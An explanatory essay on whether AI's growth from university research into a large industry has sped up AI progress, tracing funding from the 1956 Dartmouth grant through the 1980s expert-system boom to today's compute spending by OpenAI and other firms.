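# How AI's growth from academic groups to a large industry affects the pace of AI progress

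## What the question asks and what one needs to know to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that can do things for which people need intelligence, such as using language, recognising objects or proving theorems. For most of its history, a few university groups did the research, mostly with government funding. Since about 2012, companies have taken over the most advanced research, and AI has become one of the largest commercial investments in the world. The question is whether AI advances faster because it is now a large industry, and whether the need to earn money has changed what its researchers work on. The answer matters for forecasts because, if investment drives the pace, a fall in investment should slow it.

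The field got its name from a grant application. In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation, a New York charity, for $13,500 to fund a "2 month, 10 man study" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). The foundation's Robert Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. In 2026 five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI) expected to spend up to $828 billion in total on capital expenditure, meaning lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) took that total from the companies' own announcements. Most of the year's spending has already happened. A Reuters analysis, reported by Financial Express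 in *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), replaced SpaceX with Oracle and found $556.9 billion of capital spending from January to September, double the year before.

The Dartmouth grant paid for a summer of discussion, while much of the $828 billion in new construction will serve customers rather than researchers. A fairer comparison is between the grant and one company's research spending. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, which is still more than 50,000 times the Dartmouth grant after adjusting for inflation.

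### How developers make a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number, called a parameter or weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers. Software shows the model an example, measures how far its output missed, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next piece of a text.

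The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of an AI model into stages. Developers first collect data, largely from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and harmful material. They then pre-train the model on this data, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as a product. In post-training, developers refine it on narrower examples, on people's judgements of its answers, or on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer.

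All this needs compute, the computing power used to develop or run AI systems. People in the field measure it in operations (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers), in chips or in money. Chip counts usually convert different chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI held about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later.

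The training run that produces the released model is only the last step in developing it. A mistake in a run of that size is expensive, so researchers first try their ideas on small models and check whether the gains hold as the models get larger. Epoch AI notes that people in the field call these preparatory experiments "derisking runs". Researchers also train models that they never release, and use existing models to generate artificial training data. Research compute includes all of this work as well as the final run. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. The reported cost of training a model may therefore leave out most of the research compute spending behind it.

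Running a trained model is called inference, and it happens every time someone types a question into a chatbot. Companies run models for customers, and also for themselves, to write code or produce data for the next model. Inference and research use the same kinds of chip. According to Epoch AI's reading of the reported figures, OpenAI used about half of its compute for each in 2025, while research had the larger share in 2024.

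### What money can buy

Compute is the easiest of a model's inputs to buy, and companies can rent it instead of owning it. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud providers, the largest of which are called hyperscalers. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

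Much data is available on the open web, but the better kinds cost money because people have to label examples, write expert answers and build practice environments in which a program can mark the model's work. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. Researchers also cost money, and a company with enough of it can hire them from a university or a rival. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the data, labour and compute needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

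Better methods are harder to price. A company can pay for the people who look for them and for the compute on which those people test their ideas, and it may still find nothing. It may also get a good method for nothing, because somebody else published it. When the search succeeds, the result is algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI, in *AI software progress*, describes as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. Ho gives the usual arithmetic:

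effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a new method reaches a given test score with a quarter of the compute that the old one needed, a fourfold efficiency gain. A developer that adopts the method and also doubles its training compute has eight times as much effective compute as before, and can expect a model as good as the old method would have produced with eight times the original compute. Ho thinks "algorithmic" is probably a misnomer for such gains, because much of the measured gain may come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms. This matters a lot for how commerce affects progress, because a company can order better data from a supplier but can't order a new idea.

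### Three questions that people run together

The pace of AI progress is how fast the capability of the best systems rises on a particular scale, so we need to name the scale before we can ask whether progress has become faster. Rapid progress today would not show that it has, because AI could have moved just as quickly on the same scale when the field was a tenth of the size. The measurements are also poor. By Ho's count, published estimates of yearly efficiency gains in pre-training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

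If AI progress sped up as the industry grew, that would not prove that commercial growth was the cause. Over the same decades, chips got cheaper, partly because people bought them for video games, and people filled the internet with text and pictures for reasons unrelated to AI. Investors may also have arrived because the research had begun to work. Nor would a steady pace prove that the money had no effect. Many fields of research show diminishing returns, in which each further improvement takes more people and equipment than the one before. If AI is like that, it may have taken a great deal of extra money to keep the pace steady.

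Commerce could have changed what researchers work on without affecting the overall pace of progress, by moving them from problems that interest scientists to those that interest customers. This shift can be mistaken for a change in pace. If companies concentrate on AI that writes software, and the popular tests measure that skill, progress on those tests will accelerate even if work on everything else has slowed down.

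### Universities, governments and companies

AI research is usually divided among universities, governments and companies. Universities employ researchers who mostly choose their own problems, publish what they find and teach students. Government programmes fund research for a public purpose, often defence, and much of that money goes to university groups. Companies fund research from revenue or investors' money and expect a return. Governments fund research more often than they employ researchers, so a project done at a university can also count as government research because a government pays for it.

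Many cases don't fit neatly into either academia or industry. A charity paid for the Dartmouth workshop, but two of the four applicants worked in industry, Claude Shannon at Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester at IBM. Both companies supported their researchers' attendance, as did RAND, a non-profit that worked largely for the US Air Force. Corporate laboratories have also sometimes acted like universities. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that most leading models now use, including those of Google's competitors. Geoffrey Hinton split his time between the University of Toronto and Google for a decade, and Yann LeCun remained a professor at New York University while leading AI research at Facebook. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm four years later.

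Such cases affect the statistics. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts by sector the models that Epoch AI lists as notable. It puts more than nine in ten of those from 2025 under industry and only one model under academia alone. Yet its count by organisation gives Tsinghua University in Beijing four models that year, so Tsinghua must have made most of them jointly with others. Epoch AI picks notable models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for heavy citation, so the list is not complete. It is a reasonable guide to who builds the models but a much worse guide to who had the ideas, because a company's product counts as the company's even if it uses a professor's theorem.

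### Evidence from a single history

To say that commerce sped up AI is to compare what happened with a world in which AI stayed in the universities after 1956. Nobody can observe that world, so the comparison depends on what one assumes about it. Without companies, governments might have kept spending modestly, or they might have built enormous computing centres, as they built particle accelerators for physics. Commerce looks much less important if public money would have taken its place.

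Timing is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is rather weak because investment and research results have risen together over most of the period. A speed-up in progress that came only after investment grew would fit the claim that investment caused it, while an earlier speed-up would suggest that investors were following the research.

Comparing cases within AI's single history gives better evidence. Some branches of AI drew commercial money early and others drew hardly any, and some laboratories have had far more compute than others with equally able staff. The most useful cases are changes in funding or chip supply that had nothing to do with how promising the research looked, such as a budget cut made for political reasons or an export rule that keeps chips from one country's companies. If progress then slows where money or chips ran short, the explanation cannot be that investors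 had picked the most promising research. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because a poor laboratory can read a rich one's papers or train on its models' outputs. The gap between them will therefore understate how much the money helped the field as a whole.

Small samples are also a problem. For example, Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the leaders can copy what works, skip many experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax, which put 22.6% of its compute into final runs, fits this pattern, but Z.ai, which is also behind, does not. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, and the pattern mostly disappears. Because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

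One can also check each link in the causal claim separately: from revenue to compute, from compute to better methods, and from those methods to more capable systems. This helps avoid mistakes such as inferring from rising capital expenditure that research has grown in proportion. Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories do not use a large part of the world's AI compute, and doubts whether those inside Google and Meta use even half of what their parent companies own.

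Some links can be tested by experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in model efficiency from better algorithms. The researchers trained older and newer designs side by side at several sizes. At 10^15 operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced; with thirty times the compute, it was 26 times as efficient. Most of the other innovations they tested had small effects that did not grow with size. MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that growth in compute may drive what looks like progress in algorithms. If so, some of the credit that usually goes to new ideas belongs to whoever paid for the chips, although the transformer still had to be invented. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers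 extended the trend to 10^23, a hundred thousand times more compute than they had tested.

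## Small university groups and the first AI industry, 1956 to 1993

After the Dartmouth workshop, AI consisted of a few small projects. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, wrote programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, mostly with Air Force and Navy money. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started a project in 1957 after a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and in return they helped supervise his mathematics students. IBM had backed the workshop and took McCarthy into its laboratories afterwards, but it soon lost interest. An internal IBM report of about 1960 argued against broad support for AI.

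AI research began to grow in scale in 1962, when the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office. The office built up large AI centres at MIT and Carnegie, then at Stanford University, where McCarthy moved in 1963, and at the nearby Stanford Research Institute. The sums were modest by later standards. Project MAC, MIT's big computing programme, had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. Even so, ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists.

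ARPA held no formal competitions for this money and asked for no particular results. According to the Good Science Project, an official might telephone a researcher and ask whether he would like to do a project. Researchers could follow their curiosity for years. But they needed large, expensive computers and had no product that would attract other backers, so they depended on persuading one agency that great results were close. Simon and Newell said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

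### The cuts of the 1970s

Government support for automatic translation had already dried up after a damning official report in 1966. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding research that did not directly serve military needs. ARPA was also unhappy with AI researchers, who, the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled, had promised too much and then felt they could not promise less in their next proposal. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes him as saying that ARPA cut some contracts of two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". Britain's research council commissioned a report from the mathematician James Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, at Edinburgh. The report was hostile, and the government then ended its support for AI at all but two universities.

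There is little evidence of a general slump in AI from 1974 to 1980, although people often call those years the first AI winter, a period when funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. The main American society's special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. The Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson dated AI's "boomtimes" from about 1975 (Muehlhauser, 2016), and *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) calls the period "immensely fruitful". These years may be remembered as a winter because the elite laboratories lost funding and their members later wrote most of the memoirs.

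Progress did not obviously slow after Congress cut funding for political reasons, but this is limited evidence on whether money drives progress. Disappointment with the research also contributed to the cuts, and membership figures measure interest better than discovery. Other funding also replaced much of what the laboratories lost. Nilsson thought the promise of useful applications had kept up total support from government and industry. Britain seems to have fared worse. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, says British AI took ten years to recover.

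Phillips also reports that the cuts led American researchers to look to industry so they could continue their work. Commercial money thus partly replaced public money in AI, which makes it harder to say how much the commercial money added.

### A boom built on rules

The researchers' product was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions in one narrow subject. It stores rules of the form "if these things are true, then conclude that", and a separate part, the inference engine, applies them to the facts of a case. Stanford's MYCIN, from the 1970s, helped doctors choose antibiotics. One of its rules was that if a patient had a certain blood infection, and the organism had probably entered through the gut, there was "suggestive evidence" for a particular bacterium. MYCIN's recommendations were about as accurate as a physician's. Its makers then removed the medical rules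 and kept the engine as a "shell" that anyone could fill with rules about another subject.

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led this work, was getting several calls a week from companies that wanted training, joint projects or software. He concluded that "this sounds like a company," as he told the journalist Johnson (*The State of the Art*, 1984). He helped found two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. IntelliCorp began in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, which sold software for genetic engineering, and turned to shells when that market proved small. Teknowledge followed in 1981 with twenty founders from Stanford.

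MIT's researchers sold hardware instead. Most AI programs were in Lisp, a language that McCarthy had invented in the late 1950s. It suited programs that manipulate symbols and rules, but it ran slowly on ordinary computers. In the 1970s a group at MIT designed a computer around the language, and in 1980 its members split into two rival firms, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Phillips gives these figures for the four companies:

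| Firm | Founded | Main product | Sales | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 1980 | Lisp machines | 58% of a $200 million market in 1986 | Bankrupt in January 1993 |
| LMI | 1980 | Lisp machines | $10 million in 1984 | Bankrupt in April 1987 |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | KEE, a shell costing $60,000 | $22 million in 1989, its last profitable year | Moved to other business software |
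| Teknowledge | 1981 | M.1, a shell costing $12,000 | $14 million in 1988, with a $10 million loss | Merged with another troubled firm around the end of 1988 |

Investors paid a lot for a share in these businesses. LMI raised $40 million in all, although it had not made a profit since its first year. Teknowledge went public in March 1986 at 81 times its annualised earnings. That year, forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Actual revenue was around $400 million, though Phillips warns that reputable publications disagreed widely about the industry's size.

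The most persuasive example of a useful expert system came from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold VAX computers in many combinations of parts. Its staff had to turn each order into a configuration that the factory could build. John McDermott, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, designed a system called XCON to do this, with 480 rules in its first release. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1988 it had 40 expert systems in use, while the chemicals company DuPont had 100 and estimated that they saved it $10 million a year. American Express used one to help decide whether to approve card purchases, and earned a return of 45 to 67% on its investment from savings in staff time alone. The companies supplied these figures themselves, but there is no good reason to doubt that some expert systems paid for themselves.

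### The warning of 1984

In 1984, in the middle of this boom, a panel at the American AI association's annual meeting discussed whether expectations had become too high. The association's magazine published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the McDermott of XCON) chaired the panel. He asked the audience to imagine that within five years the government's programmes had failed, every start-up had closed, the large companies had lost interest and researchers were renaming their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people called this scenario the "AI Winter", but he did not think it very likely.

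Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried more about a shortage of trained researchers than about money. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to fund. Large companies were opening AI groups and often staffing them with people who had only read a book on the subject. Schank expected those groups to disappoint their employers, who would then complain to the government. Meanwhile, trained researchers were leaving for start-ups. Schank understood the attraction, since he had just started a company himself, but the departures left fewer people working on the hard problems.

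Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more hopeful. He said the officials in charge were level-headed and that government funding, once started, was likely to continue for some time. McDermott's unlikely scenario proved more accurate, although many of the start-ups survived in reduced form.

Schank's complaint is relevant to the claim that commerce speeds up research. Training a researcher takes years, so a sudden rise in spending at first mostly shifts existing researchers to different work. In this case, they shifted from unsolved problems to products.

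### Why the firms failed

"Knowledge engineers" wrote all the rules by hand. They interviewed an expert, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and went back to the expert to find out what was wrong. Experts often could not explain what they knew in terms a programmer could use. MYCIN's 475 rules had taken twenty person-years, according to a history that the essayist Gwern reviews in *ARPA and SCI*. Later projects went faster. Inference, a competitor of Teknowledge, built a first version of the American Express system, with 520 rules, in six months. But the ambitious applications needed tens of thousands of rules.

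Shells came without rules, so customers had to do this work themselves, and most could not. The firms had expected to sell a product but had to send out engineers. In the second half of 1985, services made up half of Teknowledge's sales and software a quarter. A firm that sells services has to hire more people to grow, while another copy of a program costs almost nothing to sell. The work was also hard to reuse, since a bank could not use rules written for VAX orders.

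The systems also could not handle anything outside their subject, because they had none of the background knowledge that people bring to a new case. Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, thought the answer was to write down the background knowledge as well. In the early 1980s he began Cyc, a collection of everyday facts and rules, and estimated that an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. After that the system was supposed to learn the rest by reading. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules but that Lenat's vision has not come about. This is probably the clearest evidence that expert systems had problems besides a lack of rules.

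Products and prices changed, so people also had to keep revising the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. DEC could probably afford them. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings it reported. Companies with smaller or less regular problems would have had to hire scarce specialists for a much smaller return. They also had to connect Lisp programs to databases in other languages, with programmers who did not know Lisp. Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into use.

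The Lisp machine makers had a different problem, which was competition from general-purpose computers. A special-purpose computer is worth its higher price only while ordinary computers do the same job much more slowly. Makers of general-purpose chips sold to a far larger market and could spend far more on improving their designs. By the mid-1980s a Sun Microsystems workstation could run Lisp software tolerably well. Tom Knight, who had helped to design the original Lisp machine and then joined Symbolics, thought that his company's machine was much better than Sun's but cost twice as much. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted one had bought one. By 1999 an ordinary DEC computer could emulate a Symbolics machine at about the speed of the original. The large market for general-purpose computers sped up progress in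 chips, but it also drove the specialised AI firms out of business.

These companies also relied more on government money than they appeared to. DARPA and its contractors had been among their biggest customers, and DARPA cut its spending in the late 1980s. Inference had struggled to win defence work, so it had been forced to look for private customers early, which helped it survive.

Phillips largely blames managers who came from universities and knew little about selling. There is plenty of evidence for this. Teknowledge's salesmen demonstrated M.1 to corporations with a program that chose wine to go with a meal, and Symbolics signed ten-year leases in 1986 on offices it soon did not need. But Knight thought that Symbolics would probably have struggled even under better managers, and dozens of firms with different managers ran into the same difficulties. This suggests that bad management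 was not the whole explanation, and that the failures may tell us something about AI research.

A comparison with database software also suggests that the technology limited the first AI companies. In the same years, start-ups with close university ties began to sell relational databases, which store information in linked tables. These also began as a bold idea that some people thought impractical, but they became standard in large companies and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses. People with similar backgrounds and backing to those in the AI companies succeeded when their product worked for most customers without an in-house expert.

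### Two large public programmes

Governments spent heavily on AI in the same decade without needing to make a profit, which helps separate the effect of money from the effect of the market.

In 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to spend about $500 million developing new kinds of computer and AI software, including programs that could handle ordinary Japanese. Feigenbaum praised the project at its launch in Tokyo, then returned home and warned Americans about it. In a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, he argued that Japan would use the project to become the dominant industrial power. He was a founder of two companies that stood to gain from an American response. Garvey points out that the Japanese plan was for basic research and included no commercial products.

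The United States responded to the warning by setting up a research consortium of companies and a DARPA programme called Strategic Computing. Britain responded with the $500 million Alvey programme, and European governments committed $1.5 billion over five years to a programme called ESPRIT.

By the early 1990s the Fifth Generation project had improved Japan's computing infrastructure, but it had not put Japan ahead of the United States or produced intelligent machines. American computer scientists called it a failure. Garvey objects that they never held the Western programmes to the same standard, and quotes a participant in one of those programmes, Strategic Computing, who already considered it a success because "We've got the money".

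DARPA's Strategic Computing program ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The main history of it is *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Roland and Shiman, who wrote it, found that even the program's veterans disagreed about what it had been for and what it had achieved. DARPA did have a definite plan, which was to pay for much faster computers and better AI software at the same time, and to combine them in military systems such as a driverless vehicle. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted fifteen times as many rules (30,000) and at least 120 times the speed (12,000 rules a second). It gave IntelliCorp and Teknowledge contracts for a general-purpose expert system.

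The faster computers arrived, but the expert systems could not use them. Each added rule increased the number of ways the rules could combine, and nobody found a way to organise very large sets of rules so that people could still follow what the system was doing. Knowledge engineers also could not write rules fast enough. Four years into the programme, DARPA was preparing to end both companies' contracts. The driverless vehicle mistook shadows and tracked-in dirt for the edge of the road, and DARPA gave up on it at the end of 1987. The agency then redirected its computing money towards numerical supercomputing.

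Other parts of the programme did well. It helped show that machines with thousands of processors could work and sell, and it supported the first practical speech recognition systems. It also paid for MOSIS, which made small batches of experimental chips for students and researchers and took on 1,880 projects in 1989. DART, a planning system that the US military used in the first Gulf War, reportedly saved more than the whole programme cost. A former director of DARPA, who was not a neutral judge, said that DART had repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

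The public programmes and the start-ups had different motives and raised money in different ways, but they ran into much the same obstacle. The need to earn a profit was therefore probably not what held the start-ups back.

### What the failure says about money

Commercial scale can speed up AI only if additional resources produce more capable systems, and expert systems were poor at turning resources into capability. Twice as many engineers could write roughly twice as many rules, but the system did not become twice as capable, and it became harder to maintain. A faster computer applied the same rules sooner. Investment produced a burst of activity in the early 1980s and some useful products, but no lasting acceleration, because the central method hardly improved with more money or compute.

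The collapse known as the "AI winter" was only partial. Investors' confidence and the field's reputation in America and Britain fell much further than the use of AI did. The US Commerce Department estimated the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994, more than Phillips's figure for the industry in 1990. Companies kept using rule-based software but stopped calling it AI. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

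The 1980s were arguably also not a fair test, because funding was small and computers were far too weak. Gwern puts the cost of Strategic Computing at about $2.7 billion in today's money, which DARPA had to spread over ten years and across chips, vehicles and software. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI alone spent roughly twice that total on research compute in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton has said that neural networks failed then because computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some technical details wrong.

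This is a weak defence of expert systems. Computers did become thousands of times faster, but Gwern says one could do "nothing" with an expert system on such a machine.

The objection is much stronger for neural networks, because hardly anyone had funded them. Their funding had shrunk to almost nothing after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple versions had severe limits. The most widely used AI textbook of the period did not mention them, and its main rival dismissed them in two sentences. Researchers who kept working on them called their field machine learning or pattern recognition. Neither DARPA nor the investors of the 1980s found out what large sums would do for a method that improves with compute, as the neural networks behind the second AI industry do. If they had tried, the computers of the time would probably have limited the results.

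Some of the spending may also have produced benefits too late to be counted. Researchers used MOSIS for early work on graphics chips, the kind of processor that later made large neural networks practical. DARPA also funded Carnegie Mellon's driverless vehicles, which were slow and error-prone, but later work on self-driving cars built on them. Gwern doubts that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, would exist without the DARPA races that followed in the 2000s. If he is right, any assessment of Strategic Computing in 1993 would have understated its benefits, although nobody can say how much sooner these technologies arrived because of it.

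## How AI became a large industry, 1993 to 2026

After the expert-system companies failed, few firms wanted to sell anything called AI, though many had problems that suited it. Funders in the early 1990s favoured narrow applications such as planning and understanding images, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the AI boom of the 1980s with the present one. Researchers were also replacing hand-written rules with statistics, an approach called machine learning. A programmer could give a computer millions of past card payments, marked as honest or fraudulent, and have it find which features were associated with fraud, instead of asking an expert what makes a payment suspicious. This removed most of the interviewing that had made expert systems so expensive.

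The internet supplied both training examples and customers for AI. Google, Facebook and Amazon used search and recommendation techniques that had begun in the AI community, as Senator notes. Advertising was probably the most important use. Google charged advertisers when somebody clicked, so even slightly better predictions of which advertisement a person would click on brought in money at once. Every search gave Google another example to learn from. Its translation service, which opened in 2006, learned from documents that people had translated, such as those of the United Nations. The service was free, but it made more of the web useful to Google's customers.

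Google did not sell any of this as AI. By 2012 it was earning more than $40 billion a year from advertising, about a hundred times Phillips's figure for the AI industry in 1990.

### Game chips and the 2012 contest

To draw a moving scene, a computer has to do the same simple arithmetic for millions of points on the screen, many times a second. Makers of video-game hardware therefore built graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with hundreds of small units that calculate at the same time. A neural network also needs a huge number of multiplications and additions that can run simultaneously. In 2007 Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, released software that let programmers use them for any kind of calculation. Gamers had paid for the chips' development, and researchers could now buy one for a few hundred dollars.

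Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto used two such gaming cards to enter the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph. The organisers supplied about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. They had collected the pictures from the web and paid people on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs to label them. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained a network with 60 million parameters for five or six days. A program could make five guesses per picture and failed if none matched the label. The Toronto network, later known as AlexNet, failed on 15.3% of pictures and the runner-up on 26.2%, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's article *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로*.

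A university group had achieved this with very little money, so AlexNet is poor evidence that AI needed corporate research budgets. But the group depended on chips, photographs and paid labelling that companies had made cheap for other reasons. Universities had not especially welcomed the idea either. Metz (2021) recounts in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that Hinton's own department had for years refused his request to hire a second professor in the field, and that he imagined his colleagues thinking "one crazy person working on this was enough".

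### The sale of DNNresearch

Days after the Toronto paper came out, a researcher at the Chinese search company Baidu emailed Hinton. Baidu soon offered $12 million to employ him and his two students for a few years. Other companies were contacting him too, so Hinton asked Baidu whether he could seek rival offers, and Baidu agreed. Hinton thought large companies would pay far more to buy a business than to hire three academics, so he set up a company called DNNresearch, named after the deep neural networks they worked on. He asked a lawyer how to get the best price for a company with no products or plans to make any. The lawyer suggested hiring a professional negotiator or holding an auction.

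Hinton held the auction in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where he was attending the field's main conference. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up. They bid by email without knowing who the others were. After each bid, the rest had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left, came back, and left for good at about $22 million. Baidu and Google carried on, usually bidding in the last minute or two, and Hinton later shortened the interval to half an hour.

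Hinton paused the auction close to midnight to sleep, with the bidding at $44 million. The next day he ended it and chose Google, although the bidders would probably have gone higher. Metz reports that he cared more about finding the right home for the research than about the price. Google never disclosed what it paid, as *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) noted at the time, so $44 million is the last known bid, not a confirmed price.

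Hinton told The Varsity (2013), a Toronto student newspaper, that the deal allowed him and his students "to publish whenever and whatever we like". Google paid $44 million, less than half a day's advertising revenue. Teknowledge's investors in the 1980s had paid for the prospect of selling software to other companies, whereas Google already had products and wanted people who could improve them.

Baidu made its first offer after the result, so in 2012 investment followed the research. Kai Yu, the Baidu researcher who had written to Hinton, thought that bidding against American rivals in the auction had then convinced his superiors that the technology was important.

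### Corporate laboratories that published

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, when the start-up was best known for a program that learned to play old Atari games from the picture on the screen. Later that year DeepMind hired all seven founders of two Oxford University spin-offs, three of whom kept their professorships. Facebook had opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun in 2013, and Baidu opened one in Silicon Valley in 2014. Large technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010, according to data from the firm Quid, cited in The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016).

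These laboratories published much of what they found and gave away important software. Google released TensorFlow and Facebook released PyTorch, both toolkits for building and training neural networks. Eastwood's *Study*, an article from MIT's business school, notes that both became standard in universities. Openness appealed to researchers who cared about their scientific reputation. It also did little harm to the companies' business while they earned their money from advertising, because a rival did not gain Google's users by reading its papers.

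In most industries with a strong scientific base, universities do much of the basic research and companies turn it into products. In pharmaceuticals, for example, academics can identify a new drug target at reasonable cost, and companies then pay for the clinical trials. AI no longer follows this pattern. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives the example of the transformer, which began as basic research at Google and went into commercial models almost immediately. OpenAI, then a small non-profit, was one of the organisations that built on it.

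### Why OpenAI became a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to do leading AI research outside industry. According to its founding statement, it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Donors had promised $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

OpenAI's founders had badly underestimated the cost. In March 2019 the non-profit created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power as well as new algorithms, and that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". It expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. According to VentureBeat, the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that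 would go to the non-profit.

Two other pressures contributed to the decision. Many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with cloud businesses and so did not have to pay market rates for computing (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI had also lost some expected funding when Elon Musk, its biggest early donor, reduced his commitment in 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. That October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference that OpenAI would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Fortune, 2019).

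An organisation's own reasons for letting its staff and backers profit deserve some suspicion. Shares help with hiring, and OpenAI's statement mentioned talent as well as compute. Still, the growth of its models fits the explanation that it needed money for compute. GPT-2, its language model of early 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion. A talk on the company's structure from STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, also argues that staying a non-profit would be preferable in some ways, but that large neural networks need the compute, and that most of the money AI start-ups raise goes to cloud providers.

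Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2021 because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, also chose a corporate form that could raise capital. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to do frontier research, and neither found a donor or government that would pay for it. By 2019 OpenAI, a well-known research group with rich backers, considered charity insufficient, though this doesn't prove that no public body could have funded the work.

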